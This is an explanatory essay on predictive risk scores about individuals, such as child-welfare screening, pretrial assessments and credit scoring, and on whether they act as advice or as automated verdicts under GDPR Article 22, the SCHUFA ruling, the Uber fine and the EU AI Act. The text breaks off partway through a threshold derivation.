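# Predictive models about individual people: advice to a decision-maker or automated verdict

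## How a score about a person becomes a decision

Predictive models about individual people are statistical formulas that use recorded facts about a person to estimate what that person will do or what will happen to them. American judges consult them when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial, lenders use them to grant or refuse credit, hospitals use them to choose treatments, and child-protection agencies use them to decide which reports of abuse to investigate. The output is usually a risk score, a single number that gives or ranks the likelihood of an outcome for people with the same recorded data.

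Organisations vary widely in how they use the score. In some, a staff member reads it along with the rest of the file and may disregard it. In others, the decision follows the score automatically, though a person sometimes signs it. People who study these systems disagree about when a score stops being advice and becomes a verdict, and about which of the two is acceptable when a person's liberty, income or family is at stake.

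### From records to a score

Child-protection screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is a good first case because the county has described nearly every step of the process. Hotline staff take reports of suspected abuse or neglect. For most reports, the law lets the county choose whether to open an investigation ("screening in") or dismiss the report ("screening out"). Since August 2016, a model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given staff a score to help them decide.

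*Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024) describes how the score was developed. The developers started with records of nearly 77,000 referrals from 2010 to 2014. Each record had about 800 features, which are recorded facts, such as earlier referrals, that were available at screening. The developers also needed a target variable, the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. The first version used two, a new referral and the child's removal from home. The county later dropped new referrals, because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect, and kept removal by a judge's order within two years. Training then means searching for the combination of features that best predicts which of the old cases ended in removal.

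The county cares about harm to children, but the model learned from county records, which contain removals. A removal requires a report, an investigation and a judge, so it partly reflects what institutions did. The county's public web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, nevertheless describes the score as an estimate of the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years.

When a new report arrives, a call screener checks the details with the person reporting and against official data, adds other members of the household, and runs the tool, which produces a score from 1 to 20. Under the policy for using the tool, if the score is 18 or more and a child under 16 lives in the household, the screener sees the words "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the software preselects an investigation. If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, the software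 preselects dismissal. In the remaining cases, the screener sees the number and no default. Supervisors can override either default. The investigator who later visits the family never sees the score.

People therefore act at many stages of this process. Officials chose the records, the target and the cut-offs; screeners and supervisors handle the individual report; investigators and judges deal with what follows. Practically every such system involves a human, so that fact is of little use unless we also know at which stage the person acted and what they could change.

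The model that produces the score can be very simple. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which many American courts use before trial, is a points table. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* lists nine factors, including age at arrest, a pending charge and earlier convictions, and three targets: failure to appear in court, a new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent offence. In the organisation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), an earlier misdemeanour conviction adds one point to the new-arrest total and an earlier sentence to incarceration adds two. The total is then converted to a scale from 1 to 6. Here too, recorded arrests stand in for crimes, many of which never lead to an arrest.

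### One hundred people at 30 percent

Suppose a model gives each of 100 defendants a 30 percent chance of a new arrest before trial. If 30 of them have a new arrest, the score is calibrated for this group. Calibration means that about 30 percent of all people with a score of 30 percent have the outcome, and likewise at every other score. A 30 percent rate is realistic, since 29.3 percent of the people the courts released before trial in Pierce County had a new arrest, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research.

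*Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness and machine learning, gives the idea in symbols. Let X stand for a person's recorded features and let Y equal 1 if the outcome happens and 0 if it does not. The ideal risk score is

r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x),

the frequency of the outcome among people whose features are x. The chapter likens this to a lookup table, with one frequency for each combination of features. Nothing in the table identifies which 30 of the 100 will have the outcome.

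A score leads to a decision only when someone attaches an action to it, usually by setting a threshold above or below which that action follows or is recommended. Suppose 100 defendants have scores between 25 and 35 percent, and 30 of them would be arrested again if released. If a court sets the threshold for detention at 25 percent, all 100 go to jail. The 30 are true positives, and the other 70 are false positives, people whom the model flags but who would not have had the outcome. If the court raises the threshold to 35 percent, all 100 go free, and the 30 who are arrested again are false negatives, people who have the outcome but whom the model did not flag.

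| Threshold | Flagged | True positives | False positives | False negatives | True negatives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 percent | 100 | 30 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| 35 percent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 70 |

No threshold can treat the 30 differently from the 70, because all of them have the same score. Telling them apart requires information the score does not contain.

The threshold comes from a judgement about how the benefit of acting correctly compares with the harm of acting wrongly. If B is the benefit of acting on someone who would have the outcome and H is the harm of acting on someone who would not, then acting on a person with score p does more good than harm on average when pB > (1 − p)H, or equivalently p > H/(B + H). A threshold of 25 percent therefore treats the benefit as three times the harm, which means accepting up to three false positives for each true one. The example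 has 70 false positives to 30 true ones, a little over two to one, so detention passes the court's own test.

Doctors discuss this trade-off more openly than people in most fields. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) examines a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Specialists often recommend advanced surgery when that chance is 10 percent or higher, which means accepting up to nine such operations on benign tumours for each one on a malignant tumour. The researchers consulted clinicians in different countries, who gave thresholds from 5 to 40 percent. A patient with a score of 20 percent could therefore get advanced surgery from one clinician and a different operation from another, even if both agreed about the patient's risk.

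Thresholds also work badly when a model is poorly calibrated, meaning that its predicted risks are too high or too low. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models of heart-disease risk that rank patients about equally well. They reach 0.771 and 0.776 on the standard measure, which is the chance that a random person with the outcome has a higher score than a random person without it. At the same 20 percent threshold, one model selects 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment and the other selects 206, because the second overestimates risk. Courts that adopt the PSA face a related difficulty. In the places where its developers built and tested it, people with the lowest score on both main scales had a success rate of about 90 percent, but a new jurisdiction does not know its own rate for that score until it has collected local data.

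The textbook arithmetic also assumes that the decision cannot influence the outcome, which is false for detention. A defendant in jail cannot be arrested again while on release, so a court that detains all 100 never finds out which 70 were false positives. It sees only the errors it makes by releasing people.

### Three kinds of automation

The phrase "automated decision" covers procedures that have little in common. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, another chapter of the same textbook, distinguishes three of them. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the differences with the example of a college that wants to automate its admissions.

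A college might write a rule, such as admitting everyone with a test score above a certain mark and at least one extracurricular activity, and have software apply it. Many welfare agencies determine eligibility this way. These rules don't involve machine learning, but plenty can still go wrong. In one system for allocating home caregivers, an assessor recorded that an amputee had no foot problems.

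A college might train a model on its admissions officers' past decisions, so that it predicts what an officer would probably have decided. Automated essay grading works the same way. Because the model is measured against human judgement, it will copy the faults of that judgement as well as its merits.

The last option is to predict a future outcome. The college trains a model on former students' records, estimates each applicant's grade average at the end of the first year, and admits those with the highest estimates. The model uses the weights that best predicted past grades, rather than a rule that a committee wrote or officers already applied. The Allegheny tool is of this type, as is COMPAS, a commercial model that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Wang and colleagues, who object to most uses of this method, call it predictive optimization, meaning the use of machine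 learning to predict an individual's future outcome and make a decision about that individual based on the prediction.

Prediction is the main subject here because it is where the line between advice and verdict is hardest to draw. If software misapplies a written rule, a reviewer can check the result against the rule. If it misgrades an essay, a second teacher can read the essay. But when a judge doubts a 30 percent score, the outcome that would prove it right or wrong hasn't happened yet. The judge can only replace the score with another estimate, and whether that estimate is likely to be better is an open question.

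### From advice to verdict

A model's output about a person can serve as anything from decision support to an automated verdict. Decision support is an input that a person weighs with other evidence and can depart from in practice. An automated verdict settles what happens to someone, whether or not a human formally signs the decision. Engineers have long treated automation as a matter of degree. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) distinguished between gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out, and proposed that designers could automate each to a different degree. A risk score automates the analysis. Organisations differ in how much of the selection they automate as well, and four arrangements cover most of the range.

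The lightest way to use a score is to show it only on request. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) describes these "on demand" designs and a stricter variant in which people must commit to a provisional decision before they see any recommendation. Forming a view first reduces people's reliance on wrong recommendations.

The next form is a score with a recommendation attached. The PSA alone does not direct a judge to do anything, but courts that use it are supposed to draw up a local grid that matches each pair of scores to a presumptive level of supervision. Skog and Lacoe's *Validation of the PSA in San Francisco* describes that city's version, a policy document that translates the score into a recommendation to the judge. The judge should also consider the charge, what both lawyers and any victims report, and the defendant's work and family life. That discretion is in some tension with the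 *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, which tells jurisdictions to limit the types of situation in which judges depart from the grid because otherwise "exceptions may overshadow the rule".

In the third arrangement, the score sets a default, and staff need someone's approval to depart from it. Allegheny's high-risk protocol works this way. In practice, its default was less binding than a verdict. The department's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that staff followed the default in only 61 percent of flagged referrals between December 2016 and November 2018.

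Finally, the score can trigger the action on its own. Upstart, an American lending platform, stated in 2026 that more than 90 percent of its loans are fully automated, with no human intervention on its side. Some governments let software approve applications but not refuse them. *When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024) gives the example of Norway, where software can grant some residence and citizenship applications, and a caseworker handles every application the software does not approve. Under the European Union's rules for its travel-authorisation system, ETIAS, approval is also automatic when the checks find nothing, and refusal requires a human.

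A system's official role, whether advising or deciding, can differ from its real one. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a credit score from the German agency SCHUFA was itself an automated decision, although a bank employee formally granted or refused the loan. According to Barot's explanation of the ruling in *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (2024), the employees systematically relied on the score, so their intervention was not meaningful. Other systems can affect the outcome before anyone makes the formal decision. From 2015 to 2020 the British Home Office sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and gave the riskier groups closer scrutiny. It maintained that the tool only allocated applications and did not decide them. Palmiotto reports that applicants of certain nationalities were nonetheless more likely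 to be refused.

People hold four competing views on where to draw the line between advice and an automated verdict. Some think a human must make the decision. Others care less about who formally makes it than about how far the score determines the outcome. A third group would usually let the statistical rule decide, and a fourth considers prediction the wrong basis for many decisions about individuals. They disagree about what a probability means for one person, what information models miss, whether human reviewers supply that information, and who is responsible for mistakes.

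## The view that a human being must make the decision

European data-protection regulators hold that a score may inform a decision about someone, but that a person with the authority to overrule the score must make the decision. On this view, the software's accuracy and whether it uses machine learning or a points table matter little. A bank may rank applicants by computer and a court may read a risk score, provided that somebody then considers the case and could reach a different result.

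Defenders of this view can concede that a model would make fewer mistakes than a person across 1,000 cases and still object to letting it decide any one of them. They think an institution about to take away someone's income or liberty owes that person more than a low error rate.

### What a person can do that a score cannot

Suppose a ride-hailing company's software flags a driver for taking a needlessly long route. The trip record shows the extra kilometres, but the driver knows that the police had closed the usual road. If an employee calls before suspending the account, the driver can explain, and the employee can check the explanation and will probably leave the account active. The driver has nobody to explain this to if the software suspends the account as soon as it flags the trip.

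The employee is useful partly because they know about the closed road, which was not in the company's data. A judge who faces 100 defendants with the same score likewise has some basis for distinguishing one of them after learning that this person has just found work or lost a home. Whether this is a good reason to have a human decide depends on evidence about how well judges and caseworkers use such facts. If they use them badly, they add errors, and a defender of human decisions needs other grounds.

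One of those grounds is that people have a claim to be heard by whoever is about to decide against them. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that New York could not stop a person's welfare payments without first offering a hearing. Written statements were not enough, in part because people who appear in person can see which issues trouble the decision-maker and respond to them. A model has the same defect as written statements, since it takes in only the facts its designers chose in advance. A hearing is worth little unless the listener can act on it, so this view puts great weight on the listener's authority to decide.

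Another argument for requiring a human decision is that it makes someone responsible. An employee who signs a refusal may have to defend it to the applicant, a supervisor or a court, and may be fired for carelessness. When the refusal is automated, the staff can blame the vendor, and the vendor can blame the client for the threshold it chose. This is a good argument for making someone answerable, but a weaker one for having a person review every case, because the law can also hold an organisation liable for what its software does. Reviewing every case does mean that a named person has looked at each one before any harm happens.

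### From a French act to a European rule

France was the first country to write this view into law. In 1974 the newspaper *Le Monde* revealed a government plan, SAFARI, to link official files on everyone in the country through a single identity number. The outcry led to the data-protection act of January 1978. Article 2 barred courts from using an automated profile of a person as a basis for any decision that involved judging that person's conduct. Public bodies and companies could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for a decision. French law still has the stricter rule for courts.

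Article 15 of the European Union's 1995 data-protection directive gave people the right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate such things as their work performance, creditworthiness or reliability. When the European Commission first proposed such a rule in 1990, it explained that people have an interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them, and that they lose the chance to do so if an institution judges them only by their "data shadow". In 1992 the Commission added that a human decision-maker may give a computer's output too much weight because it looks objective, and so abdicate responsibility.

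In 1992 the Commission described what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. The rule it proposed doesn't quite match that worry. Article 15 covered only decisions that a computer made alone. Someone who gives a score too much weight is still deciding, at least on paper, and so could satisfy the rule. Much of the later argument is about this mismatch.

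The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive in May 2018. Its Article 22 is now the main legal expression of the view.

### How Article 22 works

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. Regulators treat this as a ban that applies whether or not anyone complains, and the EU's Court of Justice agreed in its SCHUFA judgment. Each part of the article's wording narrows the ban.

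The regulation does not define "decision", but its preamble gives two examples, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. In the ordinary sense of the word, an organisation that only calculates a score and files it has not yet decided anything. The SCHUFA judgment was important because it departed from that ordinary meaning by treating a score as a decision in its own right.

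The decision must also have a legal or "similarly significant" effect on the person. A decision has legal effects if it ends a contract, refuses a welfare benefit or bars someone from a country. Under joint guidelines that the EU's national regulators revised in February 2018, whether an effect is "similarly significant" depends on how strongly the decision affects someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, how long the effect lasts, and whether it excludes people or discriminates against them. The effect is normally significant enough when someone loses a job opportunity or a loan, but not when they see one advertisement instead of another.

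"Solely" is the most contested word. If it meant that no human was involved, any company could avoid the ban by having an employee approve every result. The guidelines therefore require oversight that is "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies the computer's results without any real influence on them, the decision still counts as solely automated. A 2025 draft from the Dutch regulator went a little further. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, it would require reviewers to have genuine authority to overrule the algorithm and to use that authority when a case warrants it.

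Reviewers also need time to consider all the relevant data. An employee who handled 300 flagged accounts in an eight-hour day, with no breaks, would have 96 seconds for each. Even with full authority and excellent training, the employee would not have enough time to call a driver about a closed road.

Software alone may make the decision under three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, national or EU law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include its own safeguards. Under all three exceptions, tighter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

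Article 22 therefore allows for human involvement at two points. Someone can review the case before the decision takes effect, and the ban does not apply if that review is meaningful. Or software can decide under one of the exceptions, with a human reviewing the case afterwards if the person asks. Only the earlier review fully satisfies the view that a human must decide. With review on request, a loan applicant has already been refused before a human looks at the case, and an applicant who never asks gets no human review. That is a serious weakness if people don't know about the right. According to PPC Land, a survey published by the Dutch regulator in April 2026 found that nearly two in five Dutch residents were unaware of their right to human intervention.

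### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined Uber €824.99 million for letting software deactivate drivers' accounts. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (Reuters) that only one GDPR fine has been larger. That was Ireland's €1.2 billion fine on Meta for transferring data to the United States, so the Uber fine is the largest so far for automated decisions.

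The case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human-rights organisation, complained to the French regulator, the CNIL, on behalf of 171 Uber drivers. The Dutch authority took over the investigation, which covered events between 2018 and 2022, because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

During those years Uber's software monitored drivers' behavior and customer ratings. It suspended some drivers for suspected fraud, such as making unnecessary detours to raise the fare or accepting trips they did not intend to complete. Low ratings could also lead to suspension and, if they persisted, to permanent removal from the platform.

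CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) gives the legal reasoning. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in Uber's suspensions of drivers for suspected fraud and in its temporary and permanent deactivations for low ratings. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said, "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being." The authority regarded the loss of income as a significant effect. It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions, which is a separate breach.

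Uber rejects both the finding and the size of the fine. It told Reuters that its policies include human review and a chance for drivers to dispute a suspension, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it had never automated permanent deactivation. The last claim contradicts the regulator and is hard to reconcile with another statement by Uber. According to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*, Uber told the news site DutchNews that it no longer permanently deactivates accounts through automated systems alone, which suggests that it once did.

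Uber also calls the fine disproportionate, because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That number covers one year and one reason for deactivation, and it leaves out temporary suspensions, for which the regulator has not published a total. The authority in any case set the fine as a fraction of Uber's turnover, which was about €44.5 billion in 2025. The legal maximum is 4 percent of turnover, or roughly €1.78 billion, and Uber's fine was a little under half of that.

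According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber has ended the practices and appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling. Courts may well reduce or annul the fine. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis which found that courts had annulled, or companies were still challenging, close to 40 percent of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by then.

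If the regulator has the facts right, the case is a fairly easy test of Article 22, because nobody reviewed the deactivations. The regulator did not have to decide how much review would have been enough, as it would in a harder case where the company could point to someone who reviewed the decisions.

### Britain, California and Wisconsin

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, in force since 5 February 2026. These allow organisations to make most significant decisions by software alone, on almost any of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data. The old restrictions now apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data. In all other cases the organisation must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

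An Uber driver's ratings and routes are not sensitive data, so a company that automatically suspended British drivers today would probably be within the law if it offered those safeguards. The human review that Verdier wanted before a suspension could come after it. The British text is stricter than the European one in that it puts the regulators' test into the statute. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and anyone applying the test must consider how far profiling produced the decision. However, the statute also lets a minister specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count as meaningful, so a future government could lower the standard without a new act.

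California has the most concrete definition of human involvement. Its privacy regulator's rules on automated decision-making technology apply from January 2027 to businesses that use the technology's output to replace, or substantially replace, significant human decisions about lending, housing, education, employment or healthcare. To count as involved, a human must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

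The Californian definition doesn't specify how long a review must take, though a reviewer would struggle to analyse much in 96 seconds. A business that falls under the rules must notify people before using the technology and generally let them opt out. It need not offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. An earlier draft also covered software whose output was a key factor in a human's decision. The regulator dropped that part in 2025 after businesses objected, so the rules don't cover a score that strongly influences a human's decision, provided the human is properly involved.

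American courts have approached the same problem through the constitutional right to due process. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, after prosecutors linked him to a drive-by shooting. The judge had a report from COMPAS, the commercial risk model, which rated Loomis high risk on all its scales. The judge mentioned the report when ruling out probation and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that the score violated his right to an individualised sentence, and that he could not challenge it properly because the company kept its method secret.

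In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence but limited how judges may use COMPAS scores. A judge may consider a score, but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether the offender can be supervised safely in the community. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports that contain a score must carry written warnings, including that the score is based on data about groups and that the company behind COMPAS does not disclose how it weighs the factors.

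A French judge could not have based the sentence even partly on the score. Wisconsin judges can, but the limit on its influence is hard to enforce. The judge in Loomis's case stated that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the state's Supreme Court accepted this. It seems to have had little choice, because judges seldom know exactly how much one page of a file influenced them, and no appeal court can rerun the sentencing without that page. European regulators have an easier task because they examine the conditions under which a person made the decision rather than how much each factor influenced that person.

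### The proposal to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The new version would list when an organisation may make decisions by automated means alone, instead of being phrased as an individual's right. The conditions would still be contract, law and explicit consent.

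The Commission's addition to the contract exception matters more than the change of format. At present an automated decision must be "necessary" for the contract, and regulators interpret this narrowly. A company should use a less intrusive method if one would work, so an applicant can argue that automation was unnecessary because a human could have made the decision. Their guidelines accept automation where, for example, an employer receives tens of thousands of applications for one post and cannot draw up a shortlist by hand. Under the Commission's text, the fact that a human could decide would not prevent a company from using software alone.

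PPC Land notes that the proposal would have changed the analysis of Uber's conduct. Uber could have argued that it needed quick suspensions to perform its contracts with drivers, and the regulator could not have rejected that argument just because staff were able to make the decisions. But Uber would still have had to offer human intervention on request and a way to contest the decision, and the finding that it told drivers too little would still have stood. At least for contracts, the proposal would thus move the EU towards the British arrangement, in which a human is available after the decision but does not have to make it.

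The proposal needs the agreement of the European Parliament and of the member states' governments, acting through the Council of the EU. The governments seem to have abandoned the change early. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of European digital-rights groups, examined a compromise text that the Council circulated in February 2026 and found that the changes to Article 22 appeared to be gone. In June, the Council's Cypriot presidency listed the GDPR and cookie measures in its latest draft. None of the 17 items on the list, which is in the Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), concerns automated decisions. The presidency argued that simplification should not substantively change the regulation's core principles.

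On 21 October 2026 the governments agreed on their negotiating position, which probably leaves Article 22 as it is. The position grew out of the same series of drafts and follows their cautious approach to another central part of the regulation, the definition of personal data. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council kept the existing definition, which the Commission had also wanted to change.

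Parliament has not yet adopted a position. In June its civil-liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report. According to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), it largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions that the civil-liberties committee had proposed earlier that month. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), Rudl expects Parliament to adopt its position in February 2027, after which negotiations with the Council can start. The Commission's change could return in those negotiations, but so far neither institution seems keen on it. The current Article 22 applies in the meantime.

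### A signature is easy to supply

The main objection to all these rules is that a company can satisfy them, or appear to, by hiring someone to approve what the computer recommends. This costs little, and Article 22 gives companies a reason to do it, because its safeguards, including the rights to obtain human intervention and to contest the result, apply only to solely automated decisions. A token reviewer can therefore leave people worse off than an openly automated decision would. Someone rejected by software under the contract exception can demand that a person review the case, but someone rejected by an employee who glanced at the same score may have no such right under Article 22, because the decision may no longer count as solely automated.

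Defenders reply that a token reviewer does not count, and that regulators and courts can identify one. To check a reviewer's authority, they can read the company's instructions to see whether staff need permission to depart from the score, or have to justify themselves only when they do. Computer logs show how long each file stayed open. Investigators can also check whether the reviewer's screen displays the person's own account or just a number and two buttons.

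Dutch judges applied this kind of scrutiny to Uber in an earlier case. Drivers whom the company had dismissed for alleged fraud argued that software had made the decision. Uber replied that a specialist team in Kraków had reviewed their accounts. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that Uber had not shown that the human role was much more than symbolic.

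Override rates are also useful evidence of whether people are really reviewing a model's decisions, but they are easy to misread. Allegheny County's staff overrode the high-risk default often enough to show that they could. If a bank's reviewers had changed none of 10,000 refusals, a regulator would have good reason to suspect that the review was a formality. But an accurate model would leave a careful reviewer little to change, and a company that knew regulators were counting overrides could tell its staff to reverse a few decisions at random.

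Scrutiny of this kind is also slow. The French drivers complained in 2020 about events dating back to 2018, the fine came in 2026, and the appeal is still pending. A regulator can investigate a few companies this closely, while thousands of others decide for themselves whether their reviewers are good enough.

Even a thorough investigation can show only whether the conditions for a real decision were in place. A loan officer might have full authority, an hour for each file and every relevant document, and still agree with the score every time. The logs would look much the same whether the officer had thought hard about each case and found the model right or had stopped thinking about the cases months ago.

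## The view that what counts is how far the score settles the outcome

On a second view, a score is a verdict when the outcome follows from it, whoever signs the letter, and advice when people with the same score often get different outcomes because somebody weighed other evidence. A loan officer who agrees with the score every time is a hard case for anyone who asks only whether a human made the decision. The officer has the authority, time and documents needed to decide, but every applicant gets the result that the score implied.

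This standard is stricter than requiring a human decision in some cases and more lenient in others. On this view, a bank can't turn an automated refusal into a human one by having an employee sign it. But if an employer's software ranks job applicants without anyone checking the ranking, and managers then interview everyone and often hire from the bottom half, the ranking is only advice because it settles very little.

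### The SCHUFA judgment

The leading authority for this view is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a private German company that sells lenders information about consumers' creditworthiness. Its scores estimate, for example, how likely someone is to repay a loan. SCHUFA assigns the person to a group with comparable characteristics and assumes that they will behave as its other members did.

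A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded the erasure of some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. OQ complained to the data-protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, lost, and appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision.

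The Court considered each condition of Article 22. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically. As for the effect, the Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the applicant's score was too low. The Court concluded that calculating a score is an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract.

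This reasoning avoids the signature problem. If the bank's refusal were the only decision, the bank could point to the employee who issued it and argue that the process was not solely automated. The Court instead treated the earlier score, produced without human involvement, as the decision. The bank's use of the score then mattered only as evidence of how the score affected OQ.

The Court read the law this way mainly because a narrower reading would leave a gap in protection when one company produces the score and another acts on it. People have a right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. If the bank alone had made a decision, OQ could not demand that information from SCHUFA, which had it. She might demand it from the bank, but the bank generally wouldn't have it.

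The judgment has two limits. The Court of Justice adopted the words "draws strongly" from the Wiesbaden court's question without defining how strongly a lender must draw on the score. Its finding about refusals also covers only low scores. A bank may refuse nearly everyone with a poor score but look closely at the income and debts of everyone else, which would make the score a verdict for the first group and advice for the second.

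Credit scoring can still be legal after OQ's victory, because a national law can authorise it. The Wiesbaden court doubted that Germany had a valid law that did so, because the German statute regulated the use of scores but not their calculation. The Court of Justice left that question to the Wiesbaden court, but pointed out that without a valid legal basis SCHUFA would be breaking the ban.

SCHUFA responded that most of its clients considered the score important but rarely the only deciding factor. This was a sensible defence, since the ruling depends on how clients use the score.

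Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the judgment within two weeks. The public employment service had developed a model that sorted jobseekers into three groups by their estimated chance of finding work, and a lower court had allowed it because counsellors would make the final assignment. The higher court held that this was not enough and that the lower court had to find out whether the counsellors' decisions would in practice depend mainly on the model's estimate.

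The Court of Justice returned to credit scoring in February 2025 in a case about the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile-phone company had refused someone a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that the agency must explain, in terms the customer could understand, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to their data, and that handing over a formula would not be enough. An agency that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. The ruling closes much of the gap that OQ faced, but it doesn't settle how much reliance counts as strong.

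### Support tools under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates many scores before anyone has measured how much they influence decisions. It lists eight sensitive areas and, within them, particular uses that make an AI system "high-risk". These uses include assessing people's creditworthiness, selecting job applicants, deciding who gets public benefits and estimating the risk that someone will reoffend. High-risk systems are legal, but their suppliers must meet requirements such as accuracy and human oversight.

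A supplier can't avoid these requirements by promising that a human will make the decision. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement "has no effect on the classification". The classification depends on the purpose the supplier intends for the system. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so it would be odd if providing it made a system exempt.

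The Act exempts systems that do only minor work in a sensitive area, such as preparatory tasks. The European Commission gives the example of a tool that shows a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines, which can qualify because it does not evaluate anyone's claim. The tool could not qualify if it recommended refusing a particular claimant, because the Commission considers that a specific recommendation plays "a decisive role" in the decision. That is a strong assumption, since some officers ignore recommendations. The Commission also intends to judge linked systems by their combined effect, so a supplier could not gain the exemption by splitting a scoring tool into several harmless-looking modules.

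Risk scores cannot qualify for the exemption, because the Act denies it to any system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate things about a person, such as their reliability, health or likely behaviour, which is what a risk score does. In the listed uses, a model that scores named people is therefore high-risk even if the staff who see the scores ignore them.

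The Commission published the draft guidelines for consultation on 19 May 2026, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reports that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. The exclusion of profiling is in the Act itself, so changing the guidelines could not remove it.

The Act goes further for crime, banning AI systems that assess or predict the risk that a person will commit an offence based solely on profiling or an assessment of personality traits. Police may not, for instance, use a model to list likely burglars from residents' ages, addresses and family circumstances. The ban does not cover tools that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. For example, officers who have footage of a man leaving a burgled house may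 use a tool to help them evaluate his involvement.

This exception is stricter than the usual requirement of human involvement because there must first be facts about a crime. A detective with full authority and plenty of time would not satisfy it by carefully studying the list of likely burglars. A model that predicts offending from a profile combined with other evidence can fall outside the ban, but it then counts as high-risk.

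According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, the ban has applied since 2 February 2025, but the rules for high-risk systems in the listed areas will apply only from 2 December 2027. The EU postponed the high-risk rules in 2026, partly because the technical standards that suppliers need were late. Until they apply, someone with a low credit score has to rely mainly on data-protection law and the SCHUFA test.

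### Why advice can work as a default

The Commission's assumption that a recommendation is decisive needs some defence, because a judge or loan officer who is free to ignore advice might do so. People may follow the advice because of automation bias, which means they trust the system too much. Or they may see that the advice is wrong and follow it anyway, because departing from it could harm them personally.

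McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, work this second explanation out mathematically. In their model a judge either jails or releases a defendant. Let J be the cost of jailing someone who would have stayed out of trouble, and let R be the cost of releasing someone who goes on to offend. By the usual threshold arithmetic, the judge should release anyone whose probability of an offence, p, is at most J/(J + R), which is 25 percent if R is three times J. Now an algorithm recommends jail. The judge may still release the defendant, but if this turns out badly, the judge also faces an audit, hostile headlines or a lost election. Call this extra cost D. The limit falls to

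p ≤ J/(J + R + D).

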